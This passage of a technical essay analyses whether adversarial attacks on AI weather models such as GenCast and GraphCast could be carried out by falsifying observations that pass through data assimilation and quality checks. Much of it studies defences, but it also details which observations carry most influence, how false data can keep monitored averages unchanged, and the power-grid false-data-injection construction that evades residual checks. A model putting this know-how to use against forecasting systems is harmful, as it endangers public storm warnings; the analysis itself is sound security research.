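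If α is 0.5, adding 2 °C to the first observation raises the analysis by 0.93 °C at the first place and 0.27 °C at the second. Without the second observation, the changes would be 1 °C and 0.5 °C. The genuine observation at the second place therefore reduces the change there by nearly half, but reduces the change at the first place by only about 7%. An attacker who controls only the first observation cannot alter the ratio between the changes at the two places.

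In general, altering one observation changes the analysis in one fixed pattern, and the attacker controls only its strength and sign. Altering several observations allows any combination of their patterns, so the possible changes span at most as many dimensions as there are altered observations. To change the temperature in the analysis without changing the wind, for instance, the attacker would need to control enough other observations to cancel the wind part of the pattern.

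One per cent of the observations in an ECMWF window is about 300,000 numbers, while a GenCast state at one-degree resolution has over 5 million. The changes an attacker could make to the analysis by altering those observations would span at most about 6 per cent as many dimensions as the attacker could use in the published experiments. If a perturbation pointed in a random direction, the attacker could reproduce only about 6 per cent of its squared size, which corresponds to roughly a quarter of its size.

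But an attacker only needs to find a reachable perturbation that does enough damage, not reproduce a particular one. The colour image in the earlier example has about 150,000 values, and small changes to them are enough to fool a network, so 300,000 adjustable numbers may be enough too. Counting dimensions shows that the pixel-space threat model gives the attacker too much freedom, but it doesn't show that the freedom a real attacker would have is harmless.

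Some assimilation systems impose a tighter limit. An *ensemble Kalman filter* estimates the background errors from the differences between several forecasts. Hotta and Ota (2020), in *What limits the number of observations that can be effectively assimilated*, studied one that the Japan Meteorological Agency built to start its global ensemble forecasts. It runs 50 forecasts, which differ from their average in at most 49 independent ways. In the simplest version of the method, every correction to the background is a combination of these differences. Each local part of the Japanese analysis typically uses a thousand observations or more, but even an attacker who controlled all of them could change that part only by combinations of 49 patterns. Different regions can use different combinations, so the limit for the whole globe is much looser. ECMWF's 4D-Var does not have this limit.

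### Why fine detail disappears

Many of the dimensions that an attacker does have are of little use, because the assimilation almost removes some patterns. Goux and colleagues show this with a ring 40,000 km long, about the length of the equator, with an observation every 25 km. Every place on the ring is alike, so the innovations can be split into waves of different lengths, and the assimilation treats each wave separately. For each wavelength, the gain is

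b / (b + r)

where b is the part of the background-error variance at that wavelength and r is the part of the observation-error variance. This is the formula for w again, applied to waves.

Because background errors are smooth, b is large for long waves and tiny for short ones. The observation errors in this example are independent, so r is the same at every wavelength. The gain is one half where b equals r, and about 0.01 where b is a hundredth of r. At a gain of 0.01, an attacker would have to put a ripple of 7 °C into the observations to produce a ripple of 0.07 °C in the analysis.

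In the example by Goux and colleagues, the gain is close to 1 for scales above 1,000 km and close to zero below 150 km. At 50 km, the shortest wavelength the observations can represent, b is about 10⁻¹³ of r. This value depends on the assumed shape of the correlations, and a less smooth background error would make b larger at short scales. Even so, an attacker who controlled every observation on the ring could change the broad features of the analysis nearly at will but would have almost no control over its fine detail. An attacker who controlled only every tenth observation could still shift the broad features by about a tenth of the falsification.

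How much protection this offers depends on the AI model's grid. On the quarter-degree grid of the full GenCast, the shortest wave is about 55 km long at the equator, and altering observations in a pattern that fine would barely affect the analysis. On the one-degree grid, the shortest wave is about 220 km long, within the range where the gain falls from near 1 to near zero. Deng and colleagues' global test used only 2,048 cells, about 500 km across on average, so even the finest pattern on that grid is about 1,000 km long. Their method, FABLE, concentrates its changes in the finest detail, but on such a coarse grid the smoothing would leave much of that detail intact.

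Smoothing also varies between variables. Cardinali and colleagues mention that background errors in humidity are correlated over only about 180 km, and that observations have a large influence on humidity. An attacker could probably shape humidity more finely than variables whose errors are correlated over longer distances. This may matter for false forecasts of rain, which needed the smallest perturbations in the GenCast experiments.

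Improvements in data assimilation could weaken the smoothing, which would let more fine detail into the analysis, both genuine and false. Emerging methods account for the errors that neighbouring satellite measurements share. These methods can recover more fine detail because two instruments with the same error still measure the difference between two places accurately. *Observation influence diagnostic of a data assimilation system* (Cardinali, 2013) extends the two-place example to correlated observation errors. If the background errors are independent, the observation errors have a correlation of 0.9, and all errors are of equal size, raising both readings by 2 °C moves the analysis by only 0.7 °C at each place. Raising one reading by 2 °C and lowering the other by the same amount moves the analysis by 1.8 °C at each place, in opposite directions.

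### Measured influence

Meteorologists have measured the influence of observations in working systems for other purposes, such as finding out which instruments are most useful. Cardinali and colleagues used the *influence matrix*, which is the transpose of HK. Each diagonal entry is the amount by which the analysis of an observed quantity changes, at the place of observation, when the observation rises by one unit. The entry therefore gives the local effect, per unit, of falsifying a single observation. If the observation errors are independent, the entry is between 0 and 1, and one minus the entry is the influence of the background.

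For one ECMWF analysis in February 2003, with about 1.5 million observations, the average influence was 0.15, so the observations had 15 per cent of the influence and the background had 85 per cent. Cardinali later repeated the calculation for January 2008, in *Adjoint diagnostics of data assimilation systems* (2009), and for October 2011. Hotta and Ota did the same calculation for the Japanese system and also cite a Canadian result.

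| System | Date | Average influence of an observation |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, 4D-Var | February 2003 | 15% |
| ECMWF, 4D-Var | January 2008 | 7% |
| ECMWF, 4D-Var | October 2011 | 18% |
| Canada, 4D-Var | Published in 2011 | about 10% |
| Japan, ensemble Kalman filter | July 2013 | 1.6% |

None of these figures is recent, and the ECMWF ones do not show a clear trend because both the observations and the system changed between the dates. The Japanese average is low mainly because two infrared sounders supplied over 70 per cent of the observations and the system gave each of them very little weight. Hotta and Ota attribute this partly to the small number of forecasts in the ensemble. So the same false satellite data could have very different effects at two forecasting centres.

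An attacker can sometimes move the analysis by more than about 15 per cent of a falsification, because the averages describe one observation altered alone. When ten equally good instruments measure the same temperature, each has an influence of 9 per cent, and all ten together have 91 per cent. The effect of an attack that lasts for several analyses could also build up through the background.

A single observation affects the analysis most where there are few others. In the 2003 analysis, a surface-pressure report from North America or Europe had an influence of about 0.2, while isolated stations in the polar regions came close to 1. Drifting buoys averaged 0.4 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. Aircraft on lone routes over the Atlantic and Pacific had more influence than those in the crowded airspace over America and Europe. Isolated buoys and ships also had high influence in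 the Japanese system. Someone who falsified a remote buoy's reports could therefore largely determine the analysed pressure there, but could change the analysis in only one pattern.

Satellites, by contrast, supplied about 98 per cent of the observations that ECMWF used in October 2011. Most types of satellite observation had an average influence of only about 0.2 per observation, but Cardinali found that satellites accounted for 80 per cent of the summed influence of all observations. AMSU-A, a type of microwave sounder, accounted for 23 per cent, more than all surface-based observations together. Several satellites carried it, so a single satellite probably accounted for a few per cent of the total. That is more than the 1 per cent that Imgrund and colleagues assumed for an average satellite, although today's larger observing system may have reduced that share.

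A satellite instrument's influence can also vary widely between channels and regions. AMSU-A measures radiation in several channels, each sensitive to the temperature of a different layer of the atmosphere. A channel that senses air around 3 km up had an average influence of about 0.8, which Cardinali could not explain. Two channels that sense the stratosphere averaged about 0.4. Another channel had an influence of about 0.4 near the poles but at most 0.12 in the tropics. An attacker who controlled such an instrument could move the analysis much more in some layers and regions than in others.

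These calculations are approximate because the full matrix is too large to compute. Some of the values are above 1, which should be impossible under the method's assumptions. In 2003 this affected at most about 2 per cent of the observations, mostly those whose true influence was high.

The assumed errors may also be wrong. Hu and colleagues' 2023 review cites a test of the UK Met Office's high-resolution system in which the actual influence of Doppler radar winds was up to three times the theoretical value, because the real innovations differed from what the assumed errors imply. This does not mean that a falsified wind would have three times the expected effect, since the system multiplies the falsification by the gain it has computed, whether or not the assumptions behind that gain are correct.

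Weather services can track such figures routinely. NWP SAF, a European group that supports the use of satellite data in forecasting, offers a web service called *DAE Diagnostics* that compares the influence of different observation types.

### Where the linear account fails

The formula K_S d is exact only if H is linear, meaning that doubling a change in the atmosphere doubles the change in the expected measurements. This is roughly true for a thermometer, but often not for satellite and radar measurements that depend on cloud and rain. Adding a little moisture to dry, clear air in the background may hardly change the radiation a satellite should measure, but the radiation may change abruptly once a cloud forms.

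Assimilation systems handle this by treating H as linear around the background, calculating a correction, and often repeating the process around the corrected state. False observations affect that state, so they can change the gain used in the next round. For a small falsification, K_S d should remain a good approximation. For a large one in cloudy weather, the change could be larger or smaller than K_S d, and only running the full system would reveal it. The limit on dimensions still largely holds, because an attacker who alters 1,000 observations has only 1,000 numbers to choose, even if nonlinearity bends the set of reachable changes.

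In 4D-Var, H also includes the forecast model. The method searches for the state at the start of the window whose forecast best fits the observations throughout the window. A false wind report near the end of a 12-hour window can therefore alter the analysis upwind, where the air was several hours earlier. The pattern of changes that an observation produces depends on that day's weather, so the attacker cannot reuse yesterday's pattern.

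This use of the model is reliable only while small differences between forecasts grow in proportion to their initial size. Hu and colleagues cite a comparison in which this approximation broke down after 54 hours in a global model with a resolution of 80 km, but after only 1.5 hours in a regional model with a resolution of 2.2 km. A 12-hour window is well within the first limit, though the margin is probably smaller for today's finer global models. K_S d is much less reliable for regional systems that forecast individual thunderstorms.

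The background error also varies with the weather, and it tends to be large near developing storms, where forecasts go wrong fastest. Cardinali and colleagues examined buoys near a deepening low over the North Atlantic. With the usual estimation method, the background errors there were about as large as the observation errors. After the researchers let the background errors evolve with the flow for four days, the ratio of background to observation error tripled in some places.

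For a lone buoy, a rise in that ratio from 1 to 3 increases w from 0.5 to 0.9, so falsifying its pressure reading by 2 hPa would move the analysis by 1.8 hPa instead of 1 hPa. If ten equally good instruments measured the same pressure, falsifying one of them by 2 hPa would move the analysis by 0.20 hPa instead of 0.18 hPa. Redundant observations therefore protect the analysis almost as well near a storm as in calm weather, but there may be few of them over the open ocean. An attacker who wants to weaken or move a real storm there may be able to shift the analysis unusually far. Inventing a storm in settled weather would usually be harder, because the background is estimated to be much more accurate and so gets more weight.

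## Whether harmful perturbations survive assimilation

An attack computed by changing grid values directly may rely on patterns that no altered observations could produce. If so, most of it would disappear when an attacker tried to carry it out through the observing network, even if the perturbation is small. How much survives depends on how closely the patterns the AI model is most sensitive to resemble those that can pass through assimilation.

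Suppose the attacker wants to change one forecast quantity, such as the wind over London. Let g be its gradient with respect to the grid values. A small change δx in the analysis then changes the forecast by about gᵀδx. An attacker who controls the whole grid can make δx follow g exactly. An attacker who alters observations by d can only produce the change K_S d, so the forecast changes by

gᵀK_S d = (K_Sᵀg)ᵀd

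K_Sᵀg gives the influence of each altered observation on the forecast, and it can be small even where g is large. Suppose a broad pattern has a gain of 0.9 and a fine one has a gain of 0.01. Even if the AI model were ten times as sensitive to the fine pattern, falsifying the observations in the broad pattern would change the forecast nine times as much as falsifying them in the fine one.

### Real instability and model quirks

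A forecast can be sensitive to its starting state because the atmosphere itself is unstable. A little extra moisture in the air feeding a young storm can make the storm noticeably stronger a day later, and an AI model that has learned this correctly will respond the same way. A forecast can also be sensitive because the model responds in a way the atmosphere would not. Training rewards accurate forecasts from realistic starting states and does little to control the model's response to patterns that hardly ever occur in them.

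A model can have such quirks and still be accurate. If the right answer is x and a network calculates x + 0.01 sin(1000x), its error never exceeds 0.01. But its slope varies between −9 and 11, when it should be 1 everywhere, so an attacker who follows the slope would be exploiting the sine term.

Patterns that grow through real instability should survive assimilation fairly well. Forecast errors grow along them, so these patterns make up much of the background error, and a system that estimates this error well will give observations of them a lot of weight. Genuine observations of the same pattern also get more weight, which works against the attacker. But if the false pattern gets through, the physics-based forecast will go wrong too, so comparing it with the AI forecast may not reveal the attack.

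Whether a perturbation that exploits a quirk of the AI model survives assimilation depends on its pattern. If the perturbation depends on very fine detail, or on winds that do not fit the pressure, assimilation would remove most of it. If the model overreacts to a broad, balanced pattern, the perturbation could get through. The physics-based forecast would then probably differ from the AI forecast, which would at least give forecasters a warning.

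### Gradients, adjoints and singular vectors

Meteorologists were calculating gradients long before AI weather models existed. They start by linearising a physics-based model around a particular forecast, so that a matrix M turns a small change at the start into the resulting change at the end. The *adjoint* of the model, Mᵀ, works backwards. If h lists the influence of each value at the end of the forecast on the quantity of interest, then

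g = Mᵀh

gives the influence of each value at the start.

*Backpropagation*, the method behind the attacks on AI models, does the same for a neural network by multiplying the derivatives of its steps in reverse order. Building an adjoint for a physics-based model takes a lot of work, especially for clouds and rain, whereas AI software provides backpropagation automatically. Both kinds of gradient describe only how a model responds to small changes.

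*Singular vectors* are the small errors that grow fastest. To find them, one looks for the starting pattern δ that maximises

|Mδ| / |δ|

If the matrix M maps a small initial error to the resulting forecast error, the initial error that grows most is the eigenvector of MᵀM with the largest eigenvalue, and it grows by a factor equal to the square root of that eigenvalue. Suppose a forecast has only two variables, a and b, and M leaves b unchanged but adds 10b to a. An error of 1 in a stays at 1, while an error of 1 in b grows to about 10.

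The result depends on how one measures the size of the starting pattern. The GenCast attack limits only the typical change to each variable, so a jagged, unbalanced pattern counts as no larger than a smooth, balanced one with the same typical change. One could instead use δᵀB⁻¹δ, which is twice the term that penalises departures from the background in 4D-Var. Patterns that the assimilation suppresses would then count as large, and the fastest-growing patterns under this measure would be much closer to what altered observations could produce. An attack that limited this quantity would be more realistic, even without running the assimilation.

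### Whether learned gradients are physical

If an AI model's gradients match those from the adjoint of a physics-based model, its sensitivity is probably real. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, made this comparison for Xynthia, a storm that hit western Europe in 2010. Using SFNO, a successor to FourCastNet, they calculated how the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. They compared the resulting gradients with those that an earlier study had obtained from the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model.

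The two models' sensitivity patterns were very similar. Both were sensitive to a narrow band of moist air stretching from near the Azores towards Portugal, and the patterns for temperature and wind also matched well. SFNO's gradients were coarser, with lower peaks. One signal high in the atmosphere had no known physical explanation, and SFNO depended more on geopotential than on any other variable. That dependence could help an attacker, because geopotential varies smoothly over large areas and a false pattern in it might well survive assimilation.

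Baño-Medina and colleagues call the comparison purely qualitative because the two models had different variables, resolutions and starting data. It also covers only one storm, which was in SFNO's training data but made up 0.01 per cent of the samples.

They also used the gradients to perturb SFNO's starting state by amounts comparable to ordinary analysis errors, which they estimated at up to about 1 °C and 1 m/s. This raised or lowered the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s². Where the energy was 200 m²/s² (a wind of 20 m/s), a change that large would raise the wind to about 23 m/s or lower it to about 16 m/s. Perturbing the physics-based model in the earlier study had a comparable effect, so probably much of this sensitivity is real.

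A shift of 3 or 4 m/s could matter for a storm warning, but it is far less than the 30.7 m/s that the attack on GenCast added with typically much smaller changes. The two experiments are not equivalent, because the perturbation for Xynthia came from a single gradient calculation, while the attack on GenCast refined its perturbation 50 times and could change values anywhere on the globe.

*Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models* (Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok, 2025) also found physically sensible gradients, in a model with a coarse three-degree grid. The model's forecast errors depended on the weather upstream, and its errors in the middle latitudes hardly depended on the tropics. But the result for the middle latitudes is an average, which can hide irregularities that differ from day to day.

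A more controlled experiment gives less reason for confidence. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four networks to predict a simulated two-dimensional fluid heated from below. They could compute the adjoint of the simulation that produced the training data, which gave them an exact reference for the networks' gradients. All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12 per cent even after 100 steps, but their gradients differed greatly.

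| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Similarity of its gradients to the adjoint's | Error of its gradients, relative to the size of the adjoint's |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

The similarity in the table is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two patterns match apart from their size and 0 if they are unrelated. If an attacker has to use the adjoint's pattern instead of the network's own gradient, with a perturbation of the same total size, the attack keeps, to a first approximation, a share of its effect equal to the cosine similarity. It would keep about 80 per cent of its effect on IFactFormer-RB but only about 30 per cent on the Swin Transformer, even though the Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster.

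Chen and colleagues also applied small perturbations directly and found that each network responded much as its gradients predicted, so the unphysical sensitivities were real properties of the networks. The original FourCastNet uses AFNO, but a simulated fluid is much simpler than the atmosphere, so the percentages may not apply to weather models.

Accurate networks can also have unphysical gradients in an even simpler system. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network on the Lorenz-63 equations, a chaotic system with three variables. The network explained 99.99 per cent of the variation in the test data, but its gradients could be furthest from the true ones where it forecast best. GenCast's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its sensitivities are physical, though none of these studies tested GenCast.

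### Starting states that improve forecasts

Gradients can also improve a forecast. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used them to adjust GraphCast's starting state until its forecast followed the weather that ERA5 later recorded. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error after ten days by an average of 86 per cent. The method requires data on the later weather, so it cannot improve a live forecast.

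The changes were about as large as ordinary analysis errors, with a typical standard deviation of 0.33 °C for temperature about 1.5 km up and 5 metres for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. Averaged over all cases, they formed a broad pattern that strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Assimilation could probably reproduce a pattern that broad. But adding only this average to each starting state reduced the error by 1 to 2 per cent, so nearly all the benefit came from changes specific to each date.

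If the changes had only corrected errors in ERA5, they should also have helped other models. Vonich and Hakim tested this with Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. After four days, the adjusted input states reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent and Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent. The difference probably overstates how much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast, because Pangu-Weather takes only one of the two adjusted input states and does not use all of their variables.

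Vonich and Hakim (2026) tried to separate the two effects in a follow-up from November, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. For 36 dates in 2017, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They could make improvements that helped only GraphCast through small adjustments to its weights instead. Without the restriction, the new starting states reduced the error over ten days by 79 per cent in GraphCast and 14 per cent in Pangu-Weather. With it, the reductions were 31 and 21 per cent. Using the adjusted weights as well brought GraphCast's reduction to 75 per cent.

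Much of the unrestricted method's change to the starting state was therefore specific to GraphCast. This supports the concern about quirks, since an attacker using the same kind of gradient would presumably exploit them too. But a change that works only in GraphCast may still be broad and balanced enough to survive assimilation, and one that works in both models may depend on a quirk they share, because both learned from ERA5. Running the altered states through a physics-based model, as the earlier paper suggests, would be a better test.

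That paper also considers whether the optimised states might themselves be a kind of adversarial example. One of its arguments against this is that an attack maximises the model's error, whereas this method minimises it. That is not very convincing, since the attack on GenCast also minimises a loss, the distance from the forecast the attacker wants. A better argument is that the altered state makes GraphCast follow the real weather through 56 consecutive steps, which is much harder to achieve by exploiting a quirk of the model than producing one false value in one city. By November, Vonich and Hakim were less sure how much of the improvement was meaningful and how much came from overfitting to a particular sequence of weather.

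Their follow-up also explains why optimised starting states can contain fine-grained noise. If the model smooths a small ripple away in its first step, the ripple does not affect the forecast, so the optimisation does not remove it. They therefore added a penalty for such noise. Adversarial perturbations might also contain ripples that do not affect the forecast, and losing those in the assimilation would not make an attack less effective.

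### Responses to random noise

Some AI models smooth away even very strong random noise. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) added noise to the starting state that was as large as each variable's standard deviation (about 21 °C for two-metre temperature). Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and then produced realistic weather. Aurora even recovered realistic weather from a picture of a cat. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but drifted towards unphysical fields, while the noise severely disturbed GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS.

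*Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a single storm. FourCastNetv2, a version of SFNO, still predicted Florence's track accurately with noise of up to 10 per cent of each variable's standard deviation. Even at 50 per cent, the predicted track went in roughly the right direction.

But when the noise also shifted the average of each variable, the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps. The smallest shift tested was 2 per cent of the variable's mean, which for sea-level pressure is about 20 hPa over the whole globe. No plausible analysis would contain an error that large, but the result shows that a model that removes fine noise may still fail when the error is broad.

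GraphCast's poor result with strong noise does not mean that ordinary errors disrupt its forecasts. In the earlier of their two papers, Vonich and Hakim added random noise to its geopotential field, at about a quarter of the typical error in ECMWF's analysis. The resulting differences shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from the third day. GraphCast also lacks the very rapid growth of small-scale errors found in high-resolution physics-based models. A tiny ripple that survived assimilation might therefore grow faster in a physics-based forecast than in an AI one.

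These tests don't show that a model can withstand an attack, because random noise contains very little of any particular harmful pattern. But they do suggest how broad or fine the harmful patterns might be for each model. Aurora and SFNO remove so much fine noise that an attack on them may have to use fairly broad patterns, which survive assimilation. An attack on GraphCast or the AIFS may have more fine detail to exploit, but assimilation would remove most of it. If so, resistance to random noise would be a poor guide to which model is safer against altered observations. This is only a conjecture, because a model could remove random fine noise and still respond to one particular fine pattern.

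### Amplification in the GenCast attack

At the highest noise level, the attack by Imgrund and colleagues raised the temperature by 24.6 °C on average. If the background error is 1 °C, that rise is about 9,800 times the typical change to a starting value under the narrow reading of their budget, and about 350 times under the wide reading.

Errors in physics-based models double about once a day, according to the studies that Vonich and Hakim cite, so they grow fourfold in two days. To grow by a factor of 350 in that time, they would have to double about every six hours, and to grow by a factor of 9,800, about every three and a half hours. This gap doesn't show that GenCast is unphysical, because the fourfold growth describes ordinary errors, whose effects partly cancel, while the effects of the attack's changes add up.

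A fairer comparison is with the forecast error that ordinary analysis errors cause at the same place. Suppose the starting state has n independent values, each with a typical error σ. If the influence of value i on the forecast is gᵢ, ordinary errors typically change the forecast by

σ√(Σgᵢ²)

A coordinated perturbation whose standard deviation is a fraction q of σ does most damage if each change is proportional to gᵢ. It then changes the forecast by

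qσ√n × √(Σgᵢ²)

This is q√n times the effect of ordinary errors.

With the 50,000 independent values assumed earlier for the detection test, √n is about 224. If ordinary errors lead to a temperature error of 2 °C after two days, coordinated perturbations could have these effects:

| Reading of the budget | Perturbation relative to background error (q) | Effect relative to ordinary errors (q√n) | Possible change in temperature |
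|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.25% | 0.56 | 1.1 °C |
| Wide | 7.1% | 16 | 32 °C |

On the wide reading, which is likelier, coordination alone could account for the 24.6 °C change. A quirk would have to be responsible only on the narrow reading, where the change would be far beyond what realistic sensitivity could produce. The absence of such large mistakes from ordinary errors is therefore weaker evidence of a quirk than it first appears. The figures for n and the ordinary forecast error are only illustrative, but 30,000 independent values would be enough for coordination to explain the change.

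The weather that GenCast predicted is better evidence than the formula, which assumes that the effect keeps growing in proportion to the perturbation. In the real atmosphere, that could not continue for long. Ho Chi Minh City, one of the targets, averages about 28 °C, so an average-sized effect would put the temperature there above 50 °C. No small change to the real atmosphere could do that in two days, so the attack probably exploited a quirk of GenCast at the highest noise level. This argument does not apply to the weaker attacks that only just reached the threshold for extreme weather, some of which might rely largely on real instability.

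The attacks on GraphCast by Froelich and Engelke may have exploited both real atmospheric sensitivity and flaws in the model. Steering a cyclone could well rely on real sensitivity, because small differences in the surrounding winds can change a storm's path. But the attacked forecasts also had unrealistic spatial gradients, which persisted in a version of GraphCast that other researchers had retrained to represent fine detail better, so blurring in the original model does not fully explain them. An unrealistic forecast does not prove that the perturbation was unreachable through assimilation, because a model can respond badly to a starting state that assimilation could have produced.

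### The missing end-to-end experiment

To settle the question, researchers would have to search for harmful changes to the observations, run the assimilation on the altered observations, and start the forecast from the result. In symbols, the search would be for the alterations d that solve

maximise J(f(A(y + d))), with d = 0 for every observation the attacker does not control

where y is the list of observations, A the whole assimilation system including its quality checks, f the AI model and J a measure of how close the forecast is to what the attacker wants. A limit on the size of d would replace the limit on changes to the grid. The formula K_Sᵀg could guide the search, but only the full system would show how screening and nonlinear effects change the outcome.

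None of the attacks described so far tests whether harmful perturbations survive assimilation, because they all change the model's gridded input. An experiment that tested this would need to compare the optimised attack with random falsifications of the same size, to show how much the optimisation contributes, and with an unrestricted attack on the grid, to show how much the assimilation removes. Running a physics-based forecast from the tampered analysis would help to identify the cause of any error. If that forecast went wrong in the same way as the AI forecast, the attack would be exploiting real atmospheric instability, and replacing the AI model would not help. If only the AI forecast went wrong, a perturbation that exploits a quirk of the AI model would have survived the assimilation, which is the concern raised by the published attacks.

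A partial test would take much less work. Researchers could take perturbations that corrupt GenCast's forecasts, smooth them and restore the balance between variables as an assimilation system would, then run GenCast again. They should also repeat the search with this filter applied, because an attacker who knew about the smoothing would look for a perturbation that survives it. If even the repeated search failed, the case against the pixel-space threat model would be strong for attacks through observations. The full experiment would still be necessary if the search succeeded, because the filter would not represent the quality checks or the attacker's limited share of the observations.

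## Quality checks and mutually consistent false data

Altered observations must pass a forecasting centre's quality checks before they can affect its analysis. Meteorologists designed these checks to catch accidents such as failing sensors and garbled messages. The checks are good at catching one instrument that disagrees with its neighbours, but much worse at catching many instruments that are slightly wrong in the same way.

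### From plausible values to the background check

The simplest check rejects physically implausible values. *Generic QC Filters*, a guide to assimilation software from JCSDA, a US research partnership, gives the example of a filter that rejects air temperatures of 230 K (−43 °C) or below. Such limits must allow real extremes, so false data that resemble ordinary weather pass the check.

According to the *IFS Documentation Cy50r1 Part I* (2026), ECMWF also keeps a monthly blocklist of stations whose recent reports were too noisy or too biased compared with the background. The blocklist can stop a falsification that has gone on for weeks, but not one that began the same day.

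The background check tests each new observation against the short forecast. If the observation and background errors are independent, their variances add up, so the expected spread of the innovation is

s = √(σ_o² + σ_b²)

If a weather station's thermometer has a typical observation error of 1.2 °C and the typical background error at that location is 0.9 °C, the expected spread is √(1.44 + 0.81) = 1.5 °C. These error values are illustrative.

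ECMWF divides the squared innovation by s² and compares the result with fixed limits. The volume on observations lists 25 as the level at which a temperature counts as incorrect, which means an innovation of five times the expected spread, or 7.5 °C here. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation Cy50r1 Part 2 Data Assimilation* gives a much looser example for surface stations. In that example, the check flags an observation if its innovation exceeds three times the expected spread but rejects it only from 18 times, which would be 27 °C here.

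If the untampered innovation is +0.5 °C, an attacker could raise the reading by up to 7 °C under the stricter limit and by up to 26.5 °C under the looser one. The looser limit goes back to a deliberate change. Tavolato and Isaksen (2010), in *Huber norm quality control in the IFS*, explain that ECMWF relaxed the limit from about 5 to typically 15 times the expected spread because the background often misplaces extreme weather or makes it too weak. ECMWF could do this because it had a better way of handling outliers later.

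### Down-weighting during the analysis

*Variational Quality Control* (Holm, 2014) points out that if errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, an observation's weight does not depend on its value. A thermometer that is 20 °C wrong would get the same weight as one that is 1 °C wrong. ECMWF therefore reduces the weight of outliers while it calculates the analysis.

One method assumes that every observation has a small chance of containing a gross error, in which case any value within a wide range is equally likely. Let z be the difference between the observation and the current estimate of the analysis, divided by σ_o. The method multiplies the observation's weight by

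q = e^(−z²/2) / (γ + e^(−z²/2))

where γ depends on the assumed chance of a gross error and the width of the range. For a chance of 1 per cent and a range of ten typical errors, γ is about 0.0025.

The other method, the *Huber norm*, assumes that large differences are more common than in a Gaussian distribution. An observation keeps its full weight while |z| is no larger than a chosen value c, and beyond that its weight is multiplied by c/|z|. ECMWF uses this method for conventional observations, such as those from weather stations. The product of q and z measures how strongly an observation pulls the analysis towards itself.

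| Difference from the analysis (z) | Pull without down-weighting | Pull with the gross-error method | Pull with the Huber norm (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

With these settings, an attacker gains nothing by exaggerating false data beyond about three times the typical error, so the loose rejection limit matters less than it seems.

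Down-weighting also weakens the case that one average satellite could carry out the attack on GenCast. On the wide reading of the perturbation budget, a satellite that supplies one of 100 equally good observations would have to falsify its data by three to four times the typical error for an average successful attack. The pull in the gross-error column never exceeds about 2.5, so the satellite would fall short. A satellite with five times the average influence would have to falsify its data by less than the typical error, and down-weighting would hardly affect it.

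ECMWF's manual describes this method as "a type of buddy check" because an observation can regain its weight during the calculation if neighbouring observations support it. If several stations report unexpectedly low pressure, their reports pull the analysis towards the lower values, and each report then looks less like an outlier.

Lecture slides from ECMWF report that, for a storm in December 1999, the ERA-Interim reanalysis rejected or down-weighted pressure observations near the storm even though neighbouring stations supported them. With the Huber norm instead, the analysed low moved towards the lowest observed pressures, and the analysis changed by 5.6 hPa. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* reports that for almost all observing systems, outliers are not simply gross errors unrelated to the weather. Tighter checks would therefore discard some of the most valuable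 observations of dangerous storms. But checks that give outliers more weight when neighbouring observations support them do the same for false observations that support one another.

### Small deliberate changes

Imgrund and colleagues argue that existing checks cannot stop their attack because meteorologists built them for natural noise and errors, not for subtle changes chosen to do the most harm. This is clearly right for checks on single observations. In the thermometer example, a change of 0.5 °C is only a third of the expected spread, so any limit tight enough to exclude it would also exclude a large share of the genuine data.

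A change too small to notice in one observation can still show up in the average of many. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF routinely computes innovation statistics over time for each data type, instrument and area, and detects anomalies automatically. If 10,000 innovations each have a spread of 1.5 °C and are independent, their average has a standard error of only 0.015 °C. An offset of 0.1 °C would shift that average by almost seven standard errors. Real innovations are correlated, which makes the average less precise, but it remains far more sensitive than a check on one value.

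An attacker can keep the average unchanged by raising some values and lowering others. The perturbations in the GenCast experiments are designed so that the changes to each variable average zero over the globe. Regional statistics might still reveal them, unless the pattern is finer than the regions or changes from day to day. The published detection test measures only the total variance on the grid, so it does not show how well regional statistics would work.

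Natural faults can also help hide an attack. According to Dahoui and colleagues, something affects the quality of the observations every week and sometimes every day, so an anomaly alone is no reason to suspect sabotage.

### The power-grid result

Research on electricity networks shows how false data can defeat a consistency check completely. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), Liu, Ning and Reiter considered a grid operator who calculates the state of the network from many meter readings. In the notation used for weather, the readings are y = Hx + e, where x is the true state and e the measurement error. The operator's least-squares estimate is

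x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹y

The operator then looks at the *residuals*, y − Hx̂, which are the parts of the readings that the estimate fails to explain. Large residuals suggest a faulty meter. Suppose an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any change of state the attacker likes. Then

new estimate = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹(y + Hc) = x̂ + c

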